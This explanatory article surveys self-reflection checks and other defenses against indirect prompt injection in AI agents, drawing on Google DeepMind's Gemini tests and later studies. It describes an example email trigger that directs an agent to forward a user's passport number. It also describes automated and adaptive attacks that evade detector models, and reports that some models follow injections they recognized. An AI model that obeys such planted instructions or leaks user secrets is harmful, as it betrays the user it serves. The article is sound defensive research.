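# Self-Reflection Prompting as a Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection

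## What is an indirect prompt injection, and how does a model check itself for one?

An indirect prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in outside content, such as an email, a calendar entry or a web page, which an AI agent reads while working for a user. Such an agent is a large language model (a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next) that can operate other software. If the agent follows the hidden instructions, the attacker can use whatever the user has given the agent access to. One defense that needs relatively few resources is to ask the same model to review what it has read, or what it is about to do, and report whether an injection is present. Google DeepMind tested this "self-reflection" check as one of eight baseline defenses for its Gemini models in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

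### The attack

Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), the company's announcement of that work, opens with the example of a user asking an agent to summarize their latest emails. Suppose there are ten emails and an attacker sent one of them. Below the email's ordinary text, the attacker has planted a paragraph, called the trigger, that tells the assistant to find the user's passport number and forward it to a certain address before doing anything else.

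The agent first writes a tool call, a command that makes software act, to fetch the emails. Once the software returns their text, the agent should write a summary. If the attack works, it instead writes a second tool call that emails the passport number to the attacker. The mail software carries out this call as it did the first, because a tool call doesn't show whose instructions led to it. The user may still receive a good summary afterward.

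Criminals already try indirect prompt injection. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as the people who use them.

A model may obey a stranger's email because the email reaches it in the same form as the user's request. As Gupta and Tembey (2026) describe in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, an agent joins trusted instructions and outside data into a single sequence of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), and the same layers of the network handle all of it. Older software has a similar weakness called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into, say, a web form, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database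 never interprets the form's contents as a command. David C (2025) argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models have no equivalent protection, because inside the model there is no difference in kind between an instruction and data, and that there may therefore never be a complete fix.

Developers use tags to mark which parts of the sequence are the user's words and which are tool output, and they train the model to give the user's words more authority. This helps, but not enough. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) trained small classifiers on a model's internal activity while it processed identical passages inside different tags, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. When applied to text that sounded like a user but sat inside tool tags,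 the classifiers mostly identified it as user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the injected text scored lowest as user text and 70% of the time when it scored highest. Models therefore separate instructions from data partly by how the text sounds, which an attacker can control.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases in which the attack reaches its goal and, if a detector is in place, goes unflagged. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless content that a detector flags. In a non-adaptive attack, the attacker builds the trigger against the undefended model and then tries it on the defended one. In an adaptive attack, the attacker optimizes the trigger against the defended model.

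### Where self-checking came from

The idea of a model checking itself started with jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to extract text that a model's developers trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a bomb. *LLM Self Defense* (Phute, Helbling and colleagues, 2023) proposed a simple defense in which one instance of a model writes a response and a second instance checks it. The software pastes the response into a fixed question asking whether the text contains harmful content, then sends the question to the second instance, which answers "Yes, this is harmful" or "No, this is not harmful". The second instance can be the same model as the first and needs no further training.

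One experiment used 50 harmful and 50 benign responses each from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Each model judged its own responses and the other's, with the question placed either before or after the text.

| Model doing the checking | Model that wrote the text | Harmful text caught (question before / after) | Benign text flagged, FPR (question before / after) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 96% / 98% | 0% / 0% |
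| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 96% / 98% | 42% / 9% |
| Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | 100% / 100% | 80% / 38% |

Both models caught nearly all the harmful text, but they differed in false alarms. When the question came first, Llama 2 flagged even a response about how to open a spreadsheet. Moving the question to the end raised Llama 2's accuracy on text it had generated from 77% to 94.6%.

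Phute and colleagues concluded that the check cut attack success to virtually zero. Their data fit that conclusion, but the test conditions favored the check. The sample was small, and the team hand-picked Llama 2's harmful responses for being explicitly harmful. They also could not reproduce a well-known automated attack. Most importantly, nobody had written any of the text to fool the checker.

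In *RAIN*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2023) had the model check its text while writing it. The model drafts a short run of tokens, judges whether the text so far is harmful, and scores it +1 for harmless or −1 for harmful. It then rewinds, tries other continuations, and shifts probability toward those that scored well. On a standard set of sensitive questions, this raised the share of harmless responses from LLaMA 30B from 82% to 97% without any training, but took roughly four times as long to run. The gain depended heavily on how well the model could judge harm. LLaMA 7B identified harmful text correctly 52% of the time, close to chance, compared with 81% for the 30B model and 98% for Llama 2 70B. The method also helped against fixed attacks, but a footnote disclaims robustness to adaptive ones.

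A year later Brown, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs*, asked what exactly the checker should look at. They compared three arrangements:

- The checker sees only the user's input. This is the cheapest, because the system can refuse a bad request before generating anything, but the checker reads the attacker's text directly.
- The checker sees only the model's output. The system pays for a response that it may throw away, and in return the attacker has no direct line to the checker.
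- The checker sees both, which gives it the most context and costs the most.

The attacks in this study were adversarial suffixes, strings of odd-looking text that an automated search had tuned to break a model's refusals. They succeeded 95% of the time against the undefended model Vicuna, and all three arrangements brought that to nearly zero. The team then attacked the checker too. For the output-only arrangement, the prompt told the model to answer and then copy a second suffix, tuned against the checker, onto the end of its answer. With Vicuna in both roles, this raised the ASR from 0% to 67%, compared with only 21% when the checker was given both input and output. An attacker can therefore still reach a checker that receives only the output, by having the model include the attack in its answer. Brown and colleagues describe these attacks as baseline demonstrations, not the strongest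 possible.

### What changes when the target is an injection

A model that has learned what "harmful" means can recognize harmful content, such as bomb instructions, without knowing who asked for it. It often can't recognize an injection this way, because the injected instruction is often for an ordinary action, such as sending an email or deleting a calendar event, and whether that action is acceptable depends on who wanted it. Sending a passport number to a travel agent is correct if the user asked for it, but the same kind of tool call is wrong if the instruction came from an injection. This is why *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* treats safety training as no substitute for a defense, since even a "perfectly safe" model, one that never produces harmful content, can follow an injection.

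The checker therefore has to work out where an instruction came from and whether the user would want it followed. It cannot simply flag every instruction it finds in an email, because ordinary emails are full of them. For example, "Please send me the slides by Friday" is an instruction in outside content, and a useful summary of the email would mention it.

The other change concerns who gets to speak to the checker. In the design that Phute and colleagues tested, the second instance saw only what the first had written. A reviewer looking for injections will often read the suspicious email itself, and the attacker wrote that email. Nothing stops the attacker from adding a line meant for the reviewer, for instance that a security team has already approved this message. The DeepMind report acknowledges the problem: a reviewer that reads retrieved data can itself fall to an injection. (It also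 tested a classifier that never sees the untrusted content.)

### The self-reflection check, step by step

DeepMind's version keeps the simplicity of the 2023 design and changes the question.

1. The developer puts a description of prompt injection into the system prompt, the standing instructions that come ahead of everything else the model processes. The description runs to about 200 tokens.
2. The software makes an extra call to the same model and gives it something to review: the retrieved content, the model's own response, or both.
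3. The model answers YES if it finds a prompt injection and NO if it does not.
4. A YES counts as a detection.

In the email example, the version that reviews content alone gives the model the ten emails. It should answer YES because one of them contains a paragraph written to direct the assistant. That answer is right even if the agent ignored the paragraph and wrote an accurate summary. Gupta and Tembey stress that the presence of an injection is separate from its success, and that a detector may be good at spotting injections but poor at predicting whether they succeed.

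When the model reviews only the response, it sees the tool call, an email that sends a passport number to an unfamiliar address. It doesn't see the text that triggered the call unless the agent copied it into the response, so the call looks suspicious but the evidence for an injection is indirect. When the model reviews the triggering text as well, it can see that the address in the tool call came from the stranger's email, which is close to proof. But it also reads the attacker's words again, which could influence it, so how well each version detects injections has to be measured.

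If the answer is YES, a working product could block the tool call or warn the user. In scoring, an attack flagged with a YES does not count toward the ASR, even if the agent wrote exactly the tool call the attacker wanted. The FPR therefore matters too, because a check that answered YES to every inbox would reduce the ASR to zero but be useless.

The check requires one extra model call, plus the 200 tokens of description. The model also has to process the material under review a second time, which for a long document may well take more computation than the description. The added computation is still modest compared with the rewinding method, which quadruples running time, and there is no new model to train or maintain.

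How much delay a check adds depends on the variant. A check on content alone can start as soon as the emails arrive and run in parallel with the main answer, so the user may not notice a wait, provided the software holds back any tool call until the check finishes. A check on the response can't start until the model has written the response. An agent that makes twenty tool calls and checks each one before running it would be delayed twenty times.

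The DeepMind report tested self-reflection as a separate model call that returns a verdict on the agent's response. The verdict does not alter that response. An agent that has followed the trigger still writes the attacker's tool call, and the check helps only if the verdict is YES and the surrounding software acts on it. The name "self-reflection" can mislead because it suggests a model that notices a possible attack in an email and takes it into account when answering the user. That procedure is possible and might make the agent less likely to follow the trigger, but the report did not test it.

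## How well did the check work in Google DeepMind's first tests?

DeepMind's team first tested the self-reflection check on early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash and the more capable Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google retired the last versions of both models in September 2025, according to Google Cloud's list of model versions. The check caught nearly every trigger that would have worked and rarely flagged a harmless email. However, none of the attacks were adapted to evade the check, and its detection rate depended heavily on how the team set it up.

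### The test bench

Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes test cases that each start with a made-up conversation between a user and an agent that can read and send email. In the conversation, the user mentions a secret, such as a passport number. The user then asks for a summary of their last email, and the software retrieves one that the attacker controls. The attack succeeds only if the agent writes a working tool call that sends the secret to the attacker.

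The attacker doesn't know what the conversation contains, so a trigger has to work on whatever secret is there. The team tried each trigger on 500 different prompts. In the Gemini 1.5 tests, the secret was always a passport number and the tool was always email, so the results don't cover, for example, a trigger that deletes a calendar event.

Three automated methods wrote the triggers:

- **Actor-Critic:** a model run by the attacker proposes triggers and revises them according to how likely the target model is to write the malicious tool call.
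- **Beam Search:** the attack starts with a blunt request and adds random tokens to the end, keeping those that make the malicious tool call more likely.
- **Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP):** the attack searches for triggers in ordinary language, using only the text that the target model writes in response.

Without a defense, both models were easy to hijack. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that the best trigger from each attack method succeeded 82% to 98% of the time on Flash and 88% to 99% on Pro. The check was therefore tested against triggers that worked on the undefended models, although nobody had tuned them to fool the check.

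### Two measures of detection

The attack detection rate (ADR) is the share of all triggers that the check flags. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share it flags of the triggers that would have succeeded without the check.

Suppose an attack method produces 100 triggers, and 50 of them would hijack the agent. If the check flags 48 of those 50 and 17 of the other 50, its TPR is 96% (48 out of 50) but its ADR is 65% (65 out of 100). These numbers are invented but close to the real result for Actor-Critic on Flash.

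| Model | Measure | Actor-Critic | Beam Search | TAP | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | ADR | 65.1% | 68.6% | 88.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | TPR | 96% | 99.4% | 91.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | ADR | 100% | 100% | 98.7% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | TPR | 100% | 100% | 98.7% | 2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | TPR | 65% | 88% | not reported | 1.4% |

TPR is a better guide than ADR to how well the check protects a user, because missing a trigger that wouldn't have worked does no damage. On Flash, the check missed a third of all Actor-Critic triggers, but nearly all of those would have failed anyway. Of the triggers that would have worked, it missed about 9% for TAP, 4% for Actor-Critic and under 1% for Beam Search. TAP therefore has the lowest TPR on Flash, even though it has the highest ADR.

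The check caught working triggers more often than ones that failed, possibly because a trigger too garbled for the agent to follow is also too garbled for the same model to recognize as an instruction. DeepMind's team did not test this explanation.

Even TPR can make the check look safer than it is. It counts each working trigger once, but an attacker who finds one that goes unflagged can send it to many people. For defenses that change the prompt, the team reported the success rate of the best trigger, which reflects what such an attacker could do. For detectors, it reported shares across all triggers, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

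Of the detectors in the same tests, only self-reflection caught most working triggers from all three attack methods with few false alarms. Another detector was a classifier that used a different model, mostly ShieldGemma, which Google built for content moderation. In the DeepMind report, its detection rates on Pro were similar to self-reflection's, but it flagged 31.1% of harmless emails on Pro and 82.1% on Flash. A third detector, a perplexity filter, flags strings of tokens that are improbable under a language model. With its threshold set for a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 75% of Beam Search triggers on Flash and none from the other two methods, which produce readable sentences.

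Gemma-2-9B, a small model that anyone can download, did worse. It missed about a third of the Actor-Critic triggers, and ShieldGemma caught more triggers from both attacks (82% for Actor-Critic and 91% for Beam Search) with no false alarms. Self-checking thus seems to improve with the model's ability, as Li and colleagues had found when they asked LLaMA models to judge harmful text. The comparison is loose, because the team built the triggers separately for each model and calculated Gemma's FPR differently, using the worst rate on any single harmless email instead of the average.

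### The effect of wording and of what the model reviews

DeepMind's team tested three versions of the description of prompt injection given to the model, and ADR ranged from 22.8% to 81.6%. The team took this to mean that better wording could raise detection substantially. A poor result for self-reflection may therefore be due to a poor description, and a developer can't assume that a new description will work as well as one someone else has tested.

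ADR was far higher when the model reviewed only the retrieved content than when it also reviewed the response, including the planned tool call.

Part of the explanation may be that ADR counts a failed trigger as a missed attack if the model doesn't flag it. When a trigger fails, the agent responds with an ordinary summary, and a model that sees it may conclude that nothing is wrong. Including the response could therefore lower ADR without letting many more working attacks through. The team compared the two versions only by ADR, which can't show whether this happened.

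The team also compared reviewing only the retrieved content with reviewing the full prompt, which includes the system prompt and the user's conversation. ADR rose by 68.2% with the full prompt, but the team didn't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. With the retrieved content alone, the check therefore caught at most 31.8% of triggers if the figure means percentage points, or at most about 59% if it means a relative increase.

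The conversation probably helps because it contains the user's request. If the user asked only for a summary, a paragraph about sending a passport number is suspicious.

The best version of the check therefore reviewed the agent's input rather than its planned action. That version adds little delay, but it reads everything the attacker wrote.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

An FPR of 2%, the figure for Gemini 1.5 Pro, sounds low. Whether it is low enough depends on how rare attacks are.

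If one in every 10,000 emails on an email service contained an injection, and the check caught practically all injections, it would flag the injected email and about 200 of the 9,999 harmless ones. About 200 of its 201 alarms would then be false. A user who receives 100 emails a day would see two false warnings a day and a real one about every hundred days, and would probably soon start ignoring the warnings.

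Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, give the general formula. If π is the share of cases that are attacks, the share of alarms that are real, called precision, is:

precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

With π at 0.0001, TPR at 1 and FPR at 0.02, precision is about 0.005, meaning that about one alarm in 200 is real. Better detection can't help much, because the TPR is already perfect. For even half the alarms to be real, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.0001, 200 times lower than Pro's.

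This is an old problem in computer security. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) argued that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for systems that watch for intruders on a network. The problem is easy to miss in tests of AI agents because they include so many attacks. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations in which attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. They also examined AlignmentCheck, which asks a language model whether an agent's latest action pursues a goal that the user didn't set. With an open-weight model doing the checking, and attacks in 2% of sessions, there would be about nine false alarms for every correct one.

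On the web, injections appear to be rarer than the guess of one in 10,000. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million. They searched for known phrases, such as requests to ignore previous instructions, so they would have missed injections worded in other ways. The rate in email could also be quite different, since an attacker can send a message straight to a chosen victim.

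The FPR is uncertain too. DeepMind's team measured it on 1,000 spam emails that contained no triggers, combining each with 10 different prompts to produce 10,000 summaries. Flash raised no false alarms on these. But the summaries came from only 1,000 different emails, and by a common rule of thumb, no false alarms in 1,000 independent trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. In the hypothetical service, a rate of 0.3% would mean 30 false alarms for every real one.

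Spam is also only one kind of harmless email. It is a fair test in that it is full of pushy instructions, but those instructions are aimed at people. A security newsletter that quotes an injection, or a colleague's note about how to set up an AI assistant, might be harder to judge. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) found that a detector with an F1 score above 0.98 (a combined measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect) still flagged about a third of harmless texts on security-related topics. They chose these texts to provoke false alarms and tested trained classifiers, not self-reflection, so their result doesn't predict Gemini's false alarm rate. But DeepMind's results also show how much the choice of harmless text can matter. ShieldGemma flagged none of the genuine emails in the Gemma experiment, yet the classifier based on it flagged between 31% and 82% of the spam. The team's explanation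 is that content moderation training had taught ShieldGemma to react to the sort of material that spam contains.

Developers could make false alarms less disruptive by having the software act on a YES only when the agent also tries to do something risky, such as send an email. Most false alarms would then go unnoticed, because a user who asks for a summary rarely needs the agent to send anything. DeepMind's team suggests another option, which is to measure how probable the answer YES is instead of taking a plain YES or NO. A developer could then raise the threshold until the FPR was acceptable, but the check would miss more attacks. The team had tried only the plain answers.

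### Differences between models

Even within the Gemini 1.5 generation, a defense could work on one model and do little for the other. Adding examples of injections to the prompt cut the success rate of the Actor-Critic attack by 83.6 percentage points on Pro but by only 8.6 on Flash. Spotlighting, which inserts special tokens throughout untrusted text to mark it as data, worked better on Flash, where it brought the success rate down to 3%, compared with 33.4% on Pro. DeepMind's team warns that the Gemini 1.5 results often contradicted those on Gemini 2.0, and that developers need to retest defenses on each new version of a model.

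## What happens when attackers optimize against the check?

The Gemini 1.5 tests used attacks that weren't tuned to evade the check. DeepMind's team then tested the check on Gemini 2.0 Flash with the same kind of attack and with adaptive attacks, which searched for triggers while the check was running. The best adaptive triggers succeeded in about two thirds of test cases.

### The attacker's problem

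To hijack an undefended agent, the attacker needs a trigger that makes the agent write a tool call containing the user's secret. With the check in place, the same trigger must also lead the reviewing model to answer NO.

Let A_i(t) be 1 if trigger t makes the agent leak the secret in test case i, and 0 if it doesn't. Let P_i(t) be 1 if the reviewer answers NO in that case, and 0 if it answers YES. Over N test cases:

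ASR without the check = (1/N) × Σ A_i(t)

ASR with the check = (1/N) × Σ [A_i(t) × P_i(t)]

The product is 1 only when the agent leaks the secret and the reviewer misses the attack. A non-adaptive attacker searches for the trigger that scores highest on the first formula, while an adaptive attacker uses the second formula instead.

Adaptive and non-adaptive searches can choose very different triggers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a blunt trigger hijacks the agent in 490 of 500 cases, but the reviewer flags 480 of those. A subtler trigger hijacks the agent in only 300 of the 500 cases, but the reviewer flags just 60 of those. A non-adaptive attack would choose the blunt trigger, which succeeds in 10 cases (2%) with the check on. An adaptive attack would choose the subtler one, which succeeds in 240 (48%). The check is the same in both tests, but the non-adaptive result makes it look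 nearly perfect.

A check can still help against an adaptive attacker if few triggers both persuade the agent and get past the reviewer. The features that make a trigger persuasive might also make it easier for the reviewer to recognize, in which case the attacker has to trade persuasiveness against stealth. The Gemini 2.0 tests show how often that happened.

### Results on Gemini 2.0 Flash

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* gives results for a plain-text scenario in which the agent had a calendar tool and the secret was a passport number. Each figure is the ASR of the best trigger the method found, measured across 500 test cases.

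| Attack method | No defense | Self-reflection, non-adaptive attack | Self-reflection, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 44.2% | 54.6% |
| Beam Search | 98.6% | 21.2% | 66.2% |
| TAP | 100% | 18.0% | 26.0% |

In the Beam Search row, the best trigger leaked the passport number in 493 of 500 cases with no defense. The check reduced that to 106 cases when the attack wasn't optimized against it, but the adaptive attack raised the count to 331.

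Even the non-adaptive results are much worse than the Gemini 1.5 results suggest. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, the check caught 96% of the Actor-Critic triggers that would have worked. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, an Actor-Critic trigger not tuned against the check still succeeded 44.2% of the time. Some of the gap probably comes from the different measures, since the first figure is the share of working triggers caught and the second is the success rate of the single best trigger. But the model and the tool also changed, so the results can't show how much each change contributed.

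In announcing the work, Google DeepMind wrote that defenses such as Spotlighting and self-reflection "became much less effective against adaptive attacks". This is plainly true of self-reflection against Beam Search, where adapting the attack more than tripled the ASR, raising it by 45 percentage points. The ASR rose by about 10 points for Actor-Critic and 8 for TAP. With 500 test cases, the choice of cases alone is unlikely to explain rises of that size, but the searches also involve chance, and a second run might have found a better or worse trigger. The check remained fairly effective against TAP, keeping the ASR at 26% for an attack that always worked on the undefended model.

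A real attacker can choose whichever method works best. The highest attack success rate was 44.2% for non-adaptive attacks, from Actor-Critic, and 66.2% for adaptive attacks, from Beam Search. Adapting therefore raised the best success rate by 22 percentage points for an attacker who can run all three methods. That is a serious loss of protection, though about half the increase for Beam Search alone.

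Beam Search may have gained so much more than the others because some of the random tokens it adds push the reviewer toward NO without weakening the request to the agent. Brown and colleagues had seen something similar when they tuned nonsense suffixes against a checker for harmful text. TAP has less information to guide its search because it can't use the model's probability scores. If this explanation is right, the check protects better against an attacker who can't get probabilities from the model, at least until someone finds a better way to search with text alone.

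### Comparison with the other defenses

The table below gives the highest ASR that any of the three adaptive attacks reached against each of the eight defenses.

| Defense | How it works | Highest adaptive ASR |
|---|---|---|
| In-context examples | Puts examples of injections in the prompt | 98.4% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the retrieved content before the agent reads it | 95.2% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text with special tokens | 82.4% |
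| Perplexity filter | Flags improbable strings of tokens | 75.0% |
| Self-reflection | Asks the same model whether there is an injection | 66.2% |
| Retrieved data classifier | Uses a classifier to look for injections in the retrieved content | 14.8% |
| Warning | Warns the model in the prompt about instructions in retrieved content | 10.8% |
| User instruction classifier | Judges the planned action from the user's request alone | 3.0% |

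The adaptive trigger succeeded 14.8% of the time against the retrieved data classifier, but a non-adaptive trigger succeeded 68.2% of the time, and an attacker would use the more successful one. The 14.8% figure is therefore misleading when it makes the classifier look far better than self-reflection.

With a perfect search, an adaptive attack would do at least as well as the non-adaptive one, because it could choose the same trigger. The highest ASR that any trigger can reach with the defense on is therefore at least 68.2%. The adaptive attacks fell short of this because they had a limited number of attempts at a harder problem. A search that must satisfy both the agent and the classifier may get little useful feedback, since most small changes that help with one will hurt with the other.

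The perplexity filter's figure has the same problem. A non-adaptive TAP trigger reached 99.8% against it, which is unsurprising because the filter caught no TAP triggers on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

With these two corrections, self-reflection has the third-lowest ASR of the eight. Its ASR is about the same as the retrieved data classifier's and much higher than those of the warning and the user instruction classifier. The warning's result is surprising because the warning needs no second model call. A developer choosing on these numbers alone would have little reason to use self-reflection.

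However, DeepMind's team reported no false positive rate (FPR) for the Gemini 2.0 tests. The user instruction classifier's 3.0% would be much less impressive if it also blocked a large share of the actions that users wanted. So would self-reflection's result, since its low FPR on Gemini 1.5 may not have carried over. A warning flags nothing, but it could make an agent ignore instructions that the user wanted it to follow, such as those in a shared to-do list.

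### How far the results apply

All of these figures come from one model in one scenario, and the scenario seems to matter a good deal. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the next generation of models, reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash was substantially more resistant to Actor-Critic than Gemini 1.5 Flash when the attacker wanted the agent to send an email. In the calendar scenario, however, Actor-Critic hijacked the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash in 96.8% of cases.

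The choice of model may matter even more. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) tested a different self-reflection prompt, which tells the agent to verify before responding that its answer doesn't adopt any injected preference or instruction. Injected content affected 75% of GPT-4o-mini's responses with or without the prompt. On Claude Sonnet 4, the rate rose from 70% to 80% with the prompt, while on some other models it fell. With around 100 trials per condition, as in the GPT-4o-mini test, a 10-point rise could be chance. Still, there is no sign that self-reflection helps every model equally.

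DeepMind's team retested Gemini 2.5 only without a defense or with the warning, and there appears to be no published test of the self-reflection check on any later Gemini model. Later models still need some defense. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) used an automated attacker to optimize injections against GPT-5.1 and then tried them on other models. Indirect attacks succeeded 60.0% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 40.4% on GPT-5.2 and 35.9% on GPT-5.4. The experiment had no self-check, so it can't show whether one would have helped, but it does show that an attacker can develop an injection on one company's model and use it against another's without many attempts on the real target.

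The limited search also affects the result for self-reflection. The 66.2% ASR is a lower bound on what an optimized trigger can achieve, because more attempts or a better method could find a stronger one. Later work suggests that they often do.

### Later tests with stronger attacks

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using plenty of computing power and attacks designed around each defense. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Researchers had originally reported ASRs near zero for most of the defenses, but the team got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

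Spotlighting was among the 12, which allows a rough comparison with the Gemini results. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, fixed attacks against Spotlighting and another prompt-based defense had success rates as low as 1%. The team's automated search raised the rate above 95% for both, while DeepMind's adaptive attacks had reached 82.4% against Spotlighting. The models and tasks were different, but the comparison is consistent with the view that a more determined attacker could exceed DeepMind's figures. It is also a reason to doubt that the attack success rate against the warning, which also relies on the prompt, would stay near 10.8%.

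None of the 12 defenses asks the same model for a YES or NO verdict. Four are separate detectors, and the team gave its search the detector's verdict and confidence score after each attempt so that it could optimize against the agent and the detector together. Three detectors let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. Many of the successful triggers looked like routine office notes, which a detector could flag only by also flagging many harmless messages.

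MELON is the closest of the 12 defenses to self-reflection. It runs the same model twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a request to summarize the content that the tools returned. MELON flags any tool call that the model makes in both runs, because the call probably came from the content and not from the user. An attacker therefore needs a trigger that works in the normal run but not in the other, much as an attacker facing self-reflection needs one that works on the agent but not on the reviewer. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search reached an ASR of 76% against MELON without knowledge of the defense and 95% with full knowledge.

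These results don't prove that self-reflection would fail as badly. Nasr and colleagues put no fixed limit on the attacker's resources because they were testing whether a defense could be broken at all, not how much work it would take. A check that makes an attack take ten times as much work could fail their test and still be useful. But defenses may also face stronger attacks than automated search. The team also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected set of scenarios, the people collectively broke every defense, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

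Some model-based checks have reduced the success of adaptive attacks by more than self-reflection did against Beam Search on Gemini 2.0. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) tested one in medical systems with several AI agents, where the checker compares each proposed interpretation with the observations about the patient. On 100 cases, an adaptive attacker reached its target 54% to 84% of the time without the defense and 27% to 35% with it. However, the attacker had a harder job because it saw only the system's final answer and didn't know about the defense. The checker also had medical observations to compare the text with, and an email assistant usually has nothing equivalent.

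Training agents to reflect may also help. In *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), agents trained this way kept a substantially lower ASR than the comparison models while an attacker trained against them. The experiments used two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Because the agents themselves were fine-tuned, the result doesn't apply to a check that a developer adds to an existing model.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defense configurations against an attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Given enough rounds, the attacker got past all the configurations in which the model had to guard the secret on its own. Only a filter in ordinary application code held up. It checked each response before the user received it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter is easiest to build when the developer knows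 exactly what the secret is. An email agent may also need to send a passport number when the user asks, so blocking every message that contains one isn't a full solution.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested a much more limited attacker, which saw only whether an injection had succeeded, didn't know which defense was in use, and had six rounds to improve each attack. It still raised the ASR against PIGuard from zero to 28.0% on GPT-4o-mini, but only from zero to 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the increase again depended heavily on the model.

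The ASR also depended on the kind of request. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, it was 17.3% when the user had specified exactly what to do, but 54.2% when the user had left the choice of action to outside content, for example by asking the agent to complete everything on an online to-do list. An injected task can look like any other item on such a list. Ma and colleagues didn't test a self-reflection check, but one would face the same difficulty, because the reviewer would find little in the text to show that the item came from an attacker.

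The defenses that held up best in *AutoDojo* limit what the agent can do, so they don't depend on recognizing the injection. Progent and DRIFT restrict tool calls to those that fit the user's request, while ROPE and CaMeL track where information came from and stop untrusted content from controlling sensitive actions. DRIFT is the closest of the four to a self-check because it also uses a language model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task. The adaptive attack raised DRIFT's ASR on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 3.9% to 9.0%, which is still low.

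This protection also lowered the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed. DRIFT lowered it by 18 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini and 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL was the most effective defense overall, but on four of the five models it lowered task completion more than any other defense did. Progent and ROPE lowered it by at most 7 points.

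## Can a model recognize an injection that it would follow, and does a separate reviewer do better?

A self-check, in which the same model takes a second look, is useful only if the model can recognize some of the injections it would otherwise follow.

### Models often recognize the injections they follow

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on web pages. The team, from the AI search company Perplexity and two American universities, assembled 38,675 pages containing injections, along with a clean copy of each. Most of the injections came from live websites.

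Fifteen models each did two separate jobs on the test pages. In one, the model read a page and reported whether it contained an injection. In the other, it acted as an agent and carried out a user's task on the page. The models followed an injection in 11,035 cases, and in 8,182 of those (74.15%) the same model flagged the page when asked about it separately.

Suppose an agent follows 10% of injections. If a self-check caught 74.15% of the ones it would follow and the software blocked every page the check flagged, the agent would follow about 2.6% of all injections (10% × (1 − 0.7415)).

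That estimate is probably optimistic. Three language models each judged every page twice, and a page entered the collection only if they identified an injection in at least four of the six judgments. This would have removed many injections that models find hard to recognize. The team also counted partial compliance as following, such as when an agent adopted a tone that only the injection had specified, so some of the 11,035 cases may have done little harm. On the other hand, the models judged pages without seeing the user's request, and DeepMind's first tests suggest that seeing the conversation helps.

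The table gives results for four large models and for BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector the team trained. Each range covers the same pages in three text formats. The shares of injections caught are calculated from the published accuracy and false positive figures.

| Model | Injections caught | Clean pages flagged (FPR) | Pages where the model flagged the injection but also followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
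| GPT-6 Astra | 96–97% | 13.8–15.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97–98% | 19.1–21.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98–99% | 21.0–27.6% | 19.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77–80% | 3.8–4.8% | 15.8% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 92–98% | 1.4–7.4% | not an agent |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 both recognized nearly all the injections, but Sonnet 5 followed ones it had recognized about ten times as often as GPT-5.5 did. A self-check would therefore protect Sonnet 5 much more than GPT-5.5. Different instructions may partly explain why the models followed injections they could recognize. The classifier was instructed to look for attacks, while the agent was instructed to finish the whole task without pausing for confirmation.

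### False alarms and adaptive attacks on web pages

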